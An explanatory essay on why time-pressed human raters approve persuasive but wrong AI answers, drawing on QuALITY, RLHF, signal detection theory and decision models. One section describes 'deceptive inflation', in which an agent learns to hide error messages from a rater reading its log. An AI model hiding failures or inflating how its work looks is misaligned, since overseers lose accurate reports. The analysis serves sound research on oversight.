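# Time pressure, rater effort and the approval of persuasive but wrong AI answers

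## Why raters are hurried and what counts as a mistake

In AI development, a rater is a person who decides whether a model's output is correct, or which of two outputs is better. Companies use these judgments to train and evaluate language models. Raters usually work under time limits, and in some experiments they approved confident, well-argued answers that were wrong. If more time would have prevented this, companies can fix the problem by paying for longer ratings. Otherwise, raters need better tools, or somebody else has to do the checking.

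### A reading test with a 45-second limit

A reading test shows how much a short time limit can hurt readers' performance. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) published *QuALITY*, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, to test language models on long texts. They wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming, so they paid people to skim the texts and try to answer the questions.

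Each hurried annotator first read a question and its four options, with no time limit. Pressing a button then revealed the passage and started a 45-second countdown. The annotator could skim the passage or search it for keywords for 40 seconds, then had five seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. A task held ten questions and paid $2.25, plus $0.20 for each right answer. The average bonus was $1.03, or about five right answers out of ten. One question in each ten was a "catch" question that the researchers had made easy enough to answer in the time allowed, and annotators got 83.8% of those right. On the real questions their accuracy was 48.2%, with blanks scored as wrong, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

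Annotators without a time limit took 50 to 60 minutes to read the whole passage and then answer all twenty questions about it. To estimate human accuracy, the researchers had three new people answer each of 367 questions and took the majority vote, which was right 93.5% of the time.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, so the 45-point gap between them can't simply be attributed to reading properly. The first describes individuals, while the second describes majority votes by groups of three, which cancel out stray mistakes. If three people are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. Without a time limit, 91.2% of individuals' answers agreed with the gold label, meaning the answer treated as correct. But the gold label was itself the majority vote of those same annotators and the question's writer, so each annotator's answer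 helped set the label it was checked against.

The design also widened the gap between the two figures. Writers earned an extra $1.20 for each question that most hurried annotators got wrong and most careful readers got right. The researchers then discarded about 12% of the questions, because careful readers had reached no majority on the answer or had mostly called the question ambiguous or unanswerable. Unlimited time would have looked least useful on those questions. A gap of some forty points is still very large, but it was measured on questions that writers were paid to make hard to answer quickly.

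Five hurried annotators answered every question, and if at least three of them were wrong, the question went into the hard half of the dataset (3,360 questions, or 49.9%). With unlimited time, majority votes were right on 89.1% of the hard half and 97.0% of the easy half. So most of the questions that hurried annotators got wrong could be answered correctly with enough time to read. The hard half still had more than three times the error rate of the easy half, though some of its remaining errors may be mistakes in the gold label.

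### How ratings become a training signal

On a reading test a wrong answer costs somebody twenty cents. A wrong rating can do more damage, because developers train models on it. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break into three steps:

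1. People rate the model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. It takes an answer and returns a number, and training adjusts it until the answers people preferred get the higher numbers.
3. Developers adjust the original model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. No person needs to look at these answers, which is why the method is affordable.

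Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes variations that skip the second step and train directly on the preference data, but these still start from somebody's preferences. People also remain part of the process at leading companies. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers.

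None of the three steps includes a separate measure of whether an answer is true. The reward model learns what people approved, so when they approve wrong answers, training favors those answers. How much harm this does depends on the pattern of the mistakes. Casper and colleagues write a rating as *y* = *f*(*H*, *x*, *ε*), where *H* is the human, *x* is the example and *ε* is random noise. The noise tends to average out over many ratings, but mistakes that depend on *x* do not. If hurried people reliably prefer the answer that sounds more confident, the reward model will score confident-sounding answers higher, and the third step will train the model to produce more of them. A later section covers an experiment that tested this directly, with evaluators who had three or ten minutes per item.

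### Four outcomes of a judgment

A rating counts as a mistake here if it disagrees with a gold label. This restricts the subject to questions with a right answer, such as those in reading comprehension, mathematics, code and matters of fact. Many ratings have no right answer to compare with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators asked about harm or tone often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot, and that time pressure encourages snap judgments. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a serious problem, but it is separate from the mistakes defined above.

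Judged against a gold label, a rater can make two kinds of mistake. Approving a wrong answer is a false positive, and rejecting a correct one is a false negative. (In some fields, a "positive" means that a problem was found, as when a radiologist's scan shows disease.) The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves. Researchers who study AI advice use "overreliance" to mean accepting advice or output that is wrong.

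In the table below, two imaginary raters each judge 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The counts are invented.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 90 | 60 |
| Correct answers rejected (false negatives) | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong answers approved (false positives) | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 60 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |

Their accuracy is identical, but anyone worried about persuasive wrong answers would much rather hire B. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, splits performance into two parts. Discrimination is how well a rater tells right answers from wrong ones. Response bias is how readily the rater says "correct", whether or not the answer is right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe discrimination as how far apart sound and flawed work look to the judge,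 and bias as where the judge draws the line between them.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas for discrimination and bias. *H* is the share of correct answers that the rater approves, *F* is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. Both raters in the table have a *d′* of 1.53, but A has a *c* of −0.51, a lean towards approval, and B has a *c* of +0.51, an equal lean towards rejection.

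Accuracy also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If the same two raters judge a better model, with 900 correct answers in every 1,000, A's accuracy rises to 87% and B's drops to 63%, though A still approves 40% of the wrong answers. Leaning towards approval can be sensible. In the simulations in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. But a rater who leans this way can score well overall while approving a large share of the errors.

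In real people, one of the two parts can change without the other. Benk and Miller had 290 participants judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants got advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes, but neither their accuracy nor their discrimination differed significantly from that of the others. Those who got only a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision on average, while those who explored the evidence with no recommendation took 48.5 seconds and were no more accurate overall. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people whose job is to catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

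### Mistakes that time can fix and mistakes it cannot

An effort-limited error is one that the same person would avoid by working longer or harder with the same information and tools. For example, someone glances at a restaurant bill and pays it without noticing that the waiter has charged for the wine twice. They would have caught the mistake if they had spent another minute checking the bill.

Suppose someone who knows no Portuguese has to check a Portuguese translation without a dictionary. They may spot a missing paragraph or a wrong number, but even with a whole afternoon they will miss a fluent sentence that means the wrong thing. This is an ability-limited error, which remains however long the person works with the same information and tools. That last condition matters in both definitions. A dictionary or two years of evening classes would help the checker, but a dictionary is a new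 tool and the classes would produce a different rater.

Casper and colleagues draw much the same distinction. They class simple mistakes from "limited time, attention, or care" as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address them. They class the inability to judge hard tasks, even with perfect information and extended time, as fundamental. As an example, they cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, whose evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries despite having unlimited time. They also describe an intermediate case, where a rater could find the error but only through more research than anyone will pay for. By the definitions above, that error is still effort-limited.

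A single wrong rating doesn't show whether the error was effort-limited. The only way to find out is to give the same rater more time and see whether the answer changes. The QuALITY figures come close to this test because the hurried and careful annotators came from the same pool of 45 qualified workers, but the paper doesn't report the same person's answer to the same question under both conditions. On that evidence, most of the 45-second errors were effort-limited, as one would expect when the answer is in a text that any competent adult can read. The figures are much weaker evidence about errors in checking a proof.

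### Why the time is short

Careful judgment is expensive, especially from specialists. Each QuALITY question cost $9.10 to write and validate, including the cost of discarded questions. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,069 judgments of AI-written legal work from practising lawyers and valued their time at about $48,500, or nearly $16 per judgment.

Long outputs add to the time pressure on raters. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work products such as spreadsheets and slide decks, from tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. A comparison took over an hour. With nine comparisons per task and 220 tasks, that comes to roughly 2,000 hours of expert time for each model tested. The experts still agreed with one another just 71% of the time. OpenAI, which ran the project, names cost as a limitation and offers an automated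 grader as a partial substitute.

Most rating is far quicker. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged 100 items from each of two datasets, one on harmlessness and one on helpfulness. The median time per item was 47 or 48 seconds, excluding idle pauses of more than 30 seconds. The 45-second limit in QuALITY is therefore less artificial than it looks. Pay can also encourage haste. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators often earn a fixed amount per example, which rewards cutting corners.

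Models, meanwhile, have become much more accurate on QuALITY. The best system that Pang and colleagues tested in 2021 answered 55.4% of the questions correctly. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025), GPT-4o got 91.2% when given the full passages. *PEEK* (May 2026) describes the benchmark as relatively easy, with even small models above 70%. A person still needs most of an hour to read a passage and answer its questions, so someone with 45 seconds to check a current model's answer is usually less accurate than the model.

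### Time limits, low effort and lack of skill

Raters give wrong ratings because an employer or experimenter limits their time, because they choose to put in little effort (often reasonably, given the pay), or because they lack skill. Studies often mix these causes, for instance by comparing hurried crowd workers with experts who set their own pace. A difference between those groups could come from time pressure, motivation or training.

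QuALITY separates time pressure from low effort better than most studies do. The hurried annotators earned money for each right answer and did well on the catch questions, so laziness is a poor explanation for their 48.2% accuracy. Skill clearly played a part, because their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last while the limit stayed at 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues attribute the gain to better search strategies. The questions changed between rounds, so practice may not account for all of it, but a gain of 19 points with no extra time is a reason not to treat any one result as *the* accuracy of people with 45 seconds.

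Time taken is a poor measure of effort as well. In the human study for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of stories, and their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the ratings of one very fast annotator, who had extensive training in rapid literary analysis and worked at a steady pace. A rule that discarded quick work would have excluded this skilled reader, and it would not have caught anyone who left the page open while doing something else.

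## How accuracy should rise with time, in theory

QuALITY compared readers who had 45 seconds with readers who had no limit, but two time conditions can't show how accuracy changes between them. Anyone paying for raters' time also needs to know whether the tenth minute improves accuracy as much as the second, and when more time stops helping. Psychologists have collected data on this since 1911, when Henmon had people judge which of two lines was longer and compared their quick answers with their slow ones (Heitz, 2014, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*).

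### Resource limits and data limits

Norman and Bobrow (1975) asked how performance changes as a person puts more of a mental resource, such as attention, into a task. According to *Time Sharing*, a set of Hanover College lecture slides that credits the idea to them, performance is resource-limited if more attention would improve it. It is data-limited once more attention makes no difference, because the information is too poor. Someone doing long division in a noisy room is resource-limited and will do better by concentrating, while someone trying to read a number plate in a blurred photograph soon becomes data-limited.

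A *Course Handout* on resource allocation theory reproduces Norman and Bobrow's graph, in which performance rises quickly as resources are added, then more slowly, and then levels off. It also quotes their remark that "most processes have both data-limited and resource-limited regions". Whether a task such as checking code is resource-limited therefore depends on how far along the curve the rater is.

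If the resource is the rater's time, effort-limited errors disappear while the curve is still rising, and ability-limited errors remain once it is flat. The word "data" has to be read broadly to cover everything that can flatten the curve. For example, the Portuguese translation described earlier is perfectly legible, but the checker doesn't know Portuguese.

*Resources: A Theoretical Soup Stone?* argues that many effects psychologists attribute to scarce mental resources would be just as likely without any scarcity. Time is easier to measure than attention. But blaming a rater's mistakes on low effort risks the same circularity as blaming them on scarce attention, if the mistakes are the only evidence.

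### A curve with three parameters

Wickelgren (1977) gave the curve a formula that, as Heitz notes, researchers still commonly fit to their data:

*d′*(*t*) = *λ*(1 − e^(−*β*(*t* − *δ*))) for *t* > *δ*

Here *d′* is discrimination, as before, and *t* is time. A rater needs time *δ*, for instance to read the question, before doing any better than guessing. As time grows, discrimination approaches a ceiling, *λ*, and the rate *β* sets how fast it does so. Half of the remaining gap closes every 0.69/*β* units of time, which is every 42 seconds if *β* is 1 per minute.

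The parameters matter because two raters with the same score under a deadline can have quite different curves. In a 2007 experiment that Heitz describes, he and Engle sorted people by working memory and had them identify the middle letter in strings such as HHSHH, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with low working memory were less accurate at intermediate times, but they started to beat chance at the same point as the others and reached the same ceiling. Only the rate at which accuracy rose differed, so the whole gap between the groups was effort-limited.

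### Where a ceiling comes from

Wickelgren's formula describes a ceiling on accuracy but doesn't explain it. The usual explanation treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of evidence. Heitz traces this idea to Abraham Wald, Alan Turing and others, who studied problems such as how many items from a batch an inspector should examine before accepting or rejecting it. The best-known version is the diffusion model, which is unrelated to the image generators of the same name.

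Suppose a rater judges one output by adding up evidence, which is positive if it favors the right verdict and negative if it favors the wrong one. At the deadline, the rater chooses whichever verdict the total favors. Evidence arrives at an average rate *v*, called the drift, with random noise. After time *t*, the total is normally distributed with mean *vt* and variance *s*²*t*. The chance of a right verdict on this output is Φ(*v*√*t*/*s*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

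If *v* is positive, this chance rises to 100% as time goes on. Noise alone therefore never produces a ceiling, since a patient rater can average it away. A ceiling appears when some outputs are more misleading than others. Let *v* vary across outputs, normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *η*. The total evidence then has mean *μt* and variance *s*²*t* + *η*²*t*². Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

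accuracy = Φ( (*μ*/*η*) / √(1 + *s*²/(*η*²*t*)) )

As *t* grows, the term containing *s*² vanishes and accuracy approaches Φ(*μ*/*η*). Extra time removes the noise but leaves the differences between outputs.

Ratcliff (1978), in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, derived the equivalent formula for *d′*, in which *d′* equals its ceiling divided by the same square root. He tested the formula on an experiment by Reed, in which people saw a few letters and then a test letter. A signal came between 7 and 4,104 milliseconds later, and they then had to say whether the test letter had been among the earlier ones. Ratcliff had already fixed *s* and *η* when fitting other experiments, so he could not adjust the shape of the curve, and he judged the fit excellent.

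The next table uses illustrative values to compare ordinary outputs (*μ*/*η* = 1) with persuasive wrong outputs (*μ*/*η* = −0.2). In both cases, *s*²/*η*² is 60 seconds.

| Time | Accuracy on ordinary outputs | Accuracy on persuasive wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 65% | 47% |
| 1 minute | 76% | 44% |
| 3 minutes | 81% | 43% |
| 10 minutes | 83% | 42% |
| No limit | 84% | 42% |

On ordinary outputs, most of the gain in accuracy comes early. Accuracy rises about five points between one and three minutes, and about two more between three and ten. After the first few minutes, the rater must roughly double the time to halve the remaining gap in *d′*. The gap eventually closes more slowly than on Wickelgren's curve, where each halving takes the same number of seconds.

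The ceiling of 84% is the share of ordinary outputs whose evidence points the right way. After one minute the rater misjudges 24 outputs in every 100. About 13 of those have evidence that points the right way, and the rater would eventually get all of them right. The other 11 are misleading, and more time won't help. The rater also gets 5 misleading outputs right by luck and would get them wrong on further study. Unlimited time therefore cuts the errors from 24 to 16, all of them ability-limited.

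### When more time makes a rater worse

For persuasive wrong outputs, the average drift is negative, so the longer the rater looks, the more evidence accumulates for the wrong judgement. Accuracy falls from 44% at one minute towards 42%. This fall is small, and it matters more that extra time brings no improvement.

Even a conscientious rater can become more confident in a wrong answer by checking it. A rater who knows no pharmacology, for example, can check whether an explanation of a drug interaction is coherent, uses terms consistently and has a professional tone. A fluent wrong answer passes all three checks, so each one adds to the rater's confidence.

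Removing the time limit doesn't solve this either. A rater who is free to stop will usually do so when the evidence seems strong enough. Suppose the rater stops when the total reaches *a* on the right side or −*a* on the wrong side. The chance of a right verdict is then 1/(1 + e^(−2*av*/*s*²)). A more cautious rater has a larger *a*, which raises accuracy when *v* is positive and lowers it when *v* is negative. A very persuasive wrong answer also moves the total to the threshold quickly, so the rater may spend less time on it than on a clumsy correct one.

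More hopefully, the drift may change partway through. An answer may look sound for two minutes, until the rater works through the fourth step and finds that it doesn't follow. Accuracy would then fall before it rose, so a little extra time could make raters less accurate. Psychologists have seen something similar in much quicker decisions. The *Annotated diffusion model papers list*, which covers Ratcliff's work, includes a 1982 study of false statements that found evidence of changing drift, and two 1989 studies of memory in which the time course was not a steady rise.

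New evidence changes *v*, whereas extra minutes only change *t*. If a reference answer or software test result moves *μ*/*η* from −0.2 to 1 for a rater of persuasive wrong outputs, accuracy at one minute rises from 44% to 76%. No amount of time with the original material would have raised accuracy that far.

### How long a rater will choose to work

Many raters choose how long to spend instead of working to a deadline set by somebody else. A simple model of that choice uses a bonus *B* for each right verdict and a value *k* for each minute, which is what the rater could earn or enjoy doing something else. If *p*(*t*) is accuracy after *t* minutes, the rater's expected net gain is *B* × *p*(*t*) − *k* × *t*. The rater gains by continuing as long as another minute adds more than *k* to the expected bonus, and does best to stop where *B* × *p′*(*t*) = *k*, with *p′* the slope of the accuracy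 curve. Heitz describes a laboratory payment scheme with the same structure, known as "pure payoffs", in which people earn a fixed sum for a right answer and lose a little for every moment they take, whether or not they are right.

For the ordinary outputs in the table, going from one minute to three raises accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. With a bonus of $1.50, that is worth about 7 cents for two minutes' work, or $2.10 an hour, and few people would work the extra time for that. A rater whose time is worth $15 an hour would stop after about 24 seconds, with 70% accuracy. To get the same rater to work for three minutes, the company would have to offer a bonus of about $25 per item.

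The bonus in this example is more than seven times the $0.20 that QuALITY's hurried annotators earned for a right answer. A longer deadline wouldn't help such a rater, who isn't using the time already allowed, but the resulting mistakes are still effort-limited.

If raters earn a flat fee per item and another item is always waiting, raising the fee should make them faster, because each extra minute then delays a larger payment. Raising the bonus for accuracy should slow them down. Heitz reports experimental support for a related prediction, that people decide more slowly and more accurately when there is a long pause between decisions, presumably because rushing gains them few extra decisions.

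Companies can pay a bonus for accuracy only on items they can check. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses a company that checks *n* of an annotator's items and pays a bonus if the estimated quality passes a test. Because the annotator responds strategically to the test, checking more items improves the test slowly, at a rate of 1/√(*n* log *n*) rather than the exponential rate of standard theory. The paper recommends using "golden questions", whose answers are highly certain and whose format resembles that of normal items. This seems a good way to catch people who aren't trying, but it is a much weaker check on ability, because an answer that everyone is certain about is unlikely to be wrong but persuasive.

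The model also assumes that raters know how much their accuracy would improve with more time. A rater who finds a wrong answer convincing will see no reason to keep checking, whatever the bonus. The next section describes experiments that test how much larger payments improve accuracy.

### What approved errors do to training

Let *c* be the share of a language model's outputs that are correct (not the measure of bias that earlier had the same letter). TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and FPR is the false positive rate. The share of all outputs that raters approve is

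approval = *c* × TPR + (1 − *c*) × FPR

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60%. If the model improves until 75% of its outputs are correct, approval rises to 70%. But approval also reaches 70% if half of the outputs are still wrong and the wrong ones become convincing enough for raters to approve 60% of them. RLHF rewards both changes equally, so which one occurs depends on which is easier to achieve through training. On problems near the limit of a model's ability, improving the presentation may well be easier than improving the answers.

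As a model gets better at persuading raters to approve wrong outputs, training also rewards correctness less. Replacing a wrong output with a correct one raises expected approval by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR). This difference is 0.4 at the start of the example and 0.2 once the false positive rate reaches 60%. If raters approved wrong outputs more often than correct ones, training would favor wrong outputs.

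Suppose raters judge equal numbers of ordinary correct outputs and persuasive wrong ones. In the table of accuracy over time, going from one minute to no time limit raises the true positive rate from 76% to 84% and the false positive rate from 56% to 58%, so overall accuracy rises from 60% to 63%. The incentive to be right increases slightly, from 0.20 to 0.26, even though raters approve more of the wrong outputs.

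Haste can distort training even when the majority of raters chooses the better answer in every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters who have limited attention and spread it unevenly. It finds that the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores, can rank answers wrongly despite these correct majorities.

Hurried rating can penalize answers for being slow to check. In an invented example, answer A is the best and the longest, B is second best and C is poor. Raters compare each pair 100 times. They only skim A, so it beats B by just 55 to 45 and C by the same margin. B and C are short and easy to compare, and B wins by 90 to 10. Because raters compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by total wins, which are 135 for B, 110 for A and 55 for C. The reward model would therefore learn to score B above A, even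 though A won most of their direct comparisons.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a more general theory, for raters who see only part of what an AI system did. The system's behavior has some true value to the rater. The rater uses the partial record to form a belief about what probably happened, and judges the behavior by its average value under that belief. The rater's choices also contain some random noise.

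Even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then learns the apparent value of behavior and not the true value, because only the noise averages out. Lang and colleagues call any excess of apparent over true value overestimation, and any shortfall underestimation. They prove that when training on apparent value leads to worse behavior than training on true value would have, at least one of two things has happened:

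- *Deceptive inflation*: the system causes more overestimation than the best possible system would, and looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification*: the system reduces underestimation, but at a real cost. Their example is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting with an adviser proving how hard they worked, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

The proof is short if each course of behavior always produces the same record. Average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the behavior that is best to the behavior that looks best raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the first difference grows. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

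The approval formula is the special case in which a correct output is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the rater is always sure of the verdict. Average overestimation is then (1 − *c*) × FPR, the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved. Average underestimation is *c* × (1 − TPR), the share that are correct but rejected. In the earlier example these are 0.2 and 0.1, and their difference is the 10 points by which approval (60%) exceeds the share of correct outputs (50%).

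Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an AI agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains no error, the person doesn't know whether the agent skipped a difficult installation or tried it, failed and hid the failure. A trusting person tends to assume that no failure was hidden, so the agent learns to hide errors. If the person is suspicious enough, the agent no longer has an incentive to do so, and in simulations its behavior changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. But suspicion can also cause problems. In a companion example, a successful installation leaves no message, and a person who distrusts silence trains the agent to produce long logs that people don't want to read.

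The theory concerns missing information, but it extends to raters who are short of time. A person with one minute and a log of 2,000 lines sees only part of it and has to guess at the rest. Lang and colleagues give the growing time needed to evaluate everything a system does as one reason to expect partial observation. A rater who misses an error message on line 1,400 has made an effort-limited mistake, but no amount of reading would reveal a message that the agent had suppressed. Under a one-minute limit, the two cases produce the same verdict and the same reward, so training that starts with hurried raters could encourage agents both to bury errors in long logs and to suppress them.

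The analogy is imperfect because in the theory the AI's behavior determines what the rater sees, whereas a hurried rater chooses which lines to read and might skip to the end of the log.

Lang and colleagues show that developers could sometimes correct for what raters miss and recover the true values, if they knew exactly what raters believe when they see each record. In other cases, different values would produce identical ratings, so no amount of data could distinguish them. They tried the correction on four small simulated cases and got the best behavior in three, one of which they attributed to luck. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) finds that the ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs, taken across everything they might see, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. However, it would be hard to know raters' beliefs precisely enough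 to make the correction.

Showing raters more is a more direct remedy. *RLHS* (2025) considers raters who see what happened during the next *N* steps before they judge, where *N* is zero in standard RLHF. It proves that with a large enough *N*, their feedback gets arbitrarily close to that of someone who sees all the consequences. Raters could benefit greatly from this without spending longer on each judgment.

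### Where the models may fail

Ratcliff's fits concern decisions that take about a second. His values of *s* and *η* make *s*²/*η*² about a fifth of a second, while the illustrative table uses 60 seconds, about 300 times longer. The same mathematics may not hold on that scale. A person checking a proof doesn't receive evidence at a steady rate. They may learn nothing for five minutes and then find the mistake, or get bored and start guessing.

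A smooth curve can also be the average of two kinds of behavior. In the "fast guess" model that Heitz describes, people either guess at once or decide carefully, and a shorter deadline only increases the share of guesses. Yellott found good support for this in a simple color task. Swensson found that in a harder task accuracy still varied with time after he excluded the guesses, so a mix of guesses and careful decisions doesn't explain everything. But rating work may well attract both people who click through without reading and people who read, and their average would look like one person gradually improving with more time.

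A deadline may change the drift as well as limit how much evidence a rater gathers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people have more cognitive biases under time pressure. A hurried rater might, for instance, look at formatting first. If so, more time would help more than the diffusion formula implies.

In their theory of training, Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values and consistent beliefs, who makes mistakes only because of noise and missing information. They say these assumptions are false in practice and optimistic, so they expect real problems to be at least as bad. Their theorem also doesn't specify the size of the effect, so a system might inflate its performance slightly or enormously.

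### How to tell the two kinds of error apart

Based on the models, researchers could change the time, the pay, the information or the expertise, one at a time. The most direct test is to give comparable raters the same items under several randomly assigned time limits, with at least one much longer than anybody normally takes. Three limits are enough to describe a curve, according to Heitz, though studies often use five to eight. If accuracy is still rising at the longest limit, some of the errors were effort-limited. A flat curve is evidence of a ceiling only if raters used the extra time, so researchers must record how long the raters worked.

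Comparing quick and slow ratings from ordinary work is no substitute for controlling how long raters spend. Ratcliff warns that sorting responses by how long they took measures something largely unrelated to the effect of controlling the time. Raters tend to spend longer on hard items, so slow ratings can look less accurate even if every extra second helped.

To test whether raters are choosing to stop early, researchers can set no time limit and vary the bonus for accuracy. If a larger bonus makes people work longer and get more right, they had lacked motivation. If they work longer and do no better, they are probably already as accurate as they can be. If they don't work any longer, the bonus may be too small. This distinction between motivation and ability fits Ratcliff and McKoon's laboratory finding that telling people to favor speed or accuracy changes how much evidence they require,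 while the difficulty of the material changes how good the evidence is.

To change the information, researchers give raters something like a reference answer and hold the time fixed. If accuracy rises under a short time limit, the reason is ambiguous, because the new material may only have saved raters a search. For example, a rater given the relevant paragraph of a long document might have found it alone in an hour. Researchers therefore need to repeat the comparison with a generous time limit. If the gain persists, the original errors were ability-limited.

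Specialists who outperform novices in one minute might be more accurate however long both groups have, or they might just work faster, like the people with high working memory in Heitz and Engle's experiment. If novices catch up when both groups have an hour, a company can either hire specialists or pay novices for longer; otherwise, it needs the specialists.

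## Psychology experiments on hurry, stakes and belief

Psychologists and economists were studying hurry, stakes and belief long before anyone rated AI outputs. They have interrupted readers, given people six seconds to judge a news headline, and offered students a month's income for a right answer. Some of these experiments show whether hurry lowers discrimination or shifts response bias. A company might correct a shift in bias by telling raters to be stricter, but that won't restore a lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

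### Interrupting readers

Spinoza held that people accept a statement as they understand it, and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. Descartes thought they first understand it and then decide whether to believe it. If Spinoza was right, anything that cuts thinking short will leave people believing falsehoods, without making them similarly likely to doubt truths.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this with statements about the Hopi language, such as "A tica is a fox". Each statement appeared on a screen for eight seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, participants also had to respond to a tone as fast as they could, which left them less attention for the label. According to Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, participants later remembered the label correctly for 55% of true statements without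 the tone and 58% with it. For false statements, the tone reduced the figure from 55% to 35%.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, looked at whether mistakenly believing false information affects decisions. In two experiments, participants read false information about a criminal defendant, some of them while doing a distracting task. In a third, participants read false information about a college student, some of them under time pressure. Both distraction and time pressure led people to believe the false information.

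In the sentencing experiment described on the website Read the Sequences, some statements in the crime reports were labeled as false. These statements either excused the crime or made it sound worse. Distracted readers, who had to watch for the number 5 in strings of digits crawling past, recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it sound worse. Readers without this task recommended 6.03 years when the false statements excused the crime and 7.03 years when they made it sound worse.

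By that measure, most of the error was due to limited effort, though a gap of a year remained. Pantazi and colleagues (2018) cite several studies in which people kept using information despite an explicit warning that it was false.

Later researchers have found several problems with the Spinozan explanation. Hasson and colleagues pointed out that learning that a tica is *not* a fox tells you almost nothing, so you can only remember it by storing the sentence with a "false" tag, which you can easily lose if interrupted. Learning that somebody does not own a television, by contrast, suggests what sort of person they are. In an experiment with 20 Princeton students, interruption damaged memory for false statements of the first kind but had no effect on the second. In another experiment, 16 students were slower to recognize words that a statement implied when they didn't yet know whether the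 statement was true than when they knew it was, which is hard to explain if understanding a statement already means believing it.

Guessing may account for much of the rest. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019), in *More Evidence Against the Spinozan Model*, found that mental load also weakens memory for "true" labels. If people who have forgotten a label tend to guess "true", guessing will hide the memory loss for "true" labels and exaggerate it for "false" ones. When Street and Kingstone (2016) let people under load say they were unsure, the bias towards believing disappeared. Defenders of Spinoza can still reply that, according to *Belief*, people later reason from information they accepted under load, as they would from a real belief.

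Knowledge and plausibility also affect whether people believe a claim. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* notes that even distracted people quickly recognize "soft soap is edible" as false. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. When the claims were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false, and when the claims were implausible, they did the opposite.

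The plausibility result is the worrying one for raters, since a persuasive wrong answer is plausible almost by definition. The guessing result suggests that letting raters answer "unsure" would be an easy partial remedy, because a form with only two buttons will record a hurried person's guess as a judgment.

### Arguments and surface cues

Gilbert's participants only had to remember which statements the experimenter had called false, but raters must judge whether an answer is correct from the answer itself and any argument that comes with it. Two theories from the 1980s describe how people make such judgments.

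Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model distinguishes a central route, on which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, on which they rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials. People mostly take the central route when they are both willing and able to think. Shelly Chaiken made a similar distinction in her heuristic-systematic model, but stressed that people can do both at once. Under both models, distraction or lack of interest should make argument quality matter less and cues matter more.

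In 1976, Petty, Wells and Brock had students listen to a message about university tuition while recording flashes on a screen. As the flashes became more distracting, messages with strong arguments persuaded the students less and messages with weak arguments persuaded them more. In signal detection terms, the students became worse at discriminating between strong and weak arguments.

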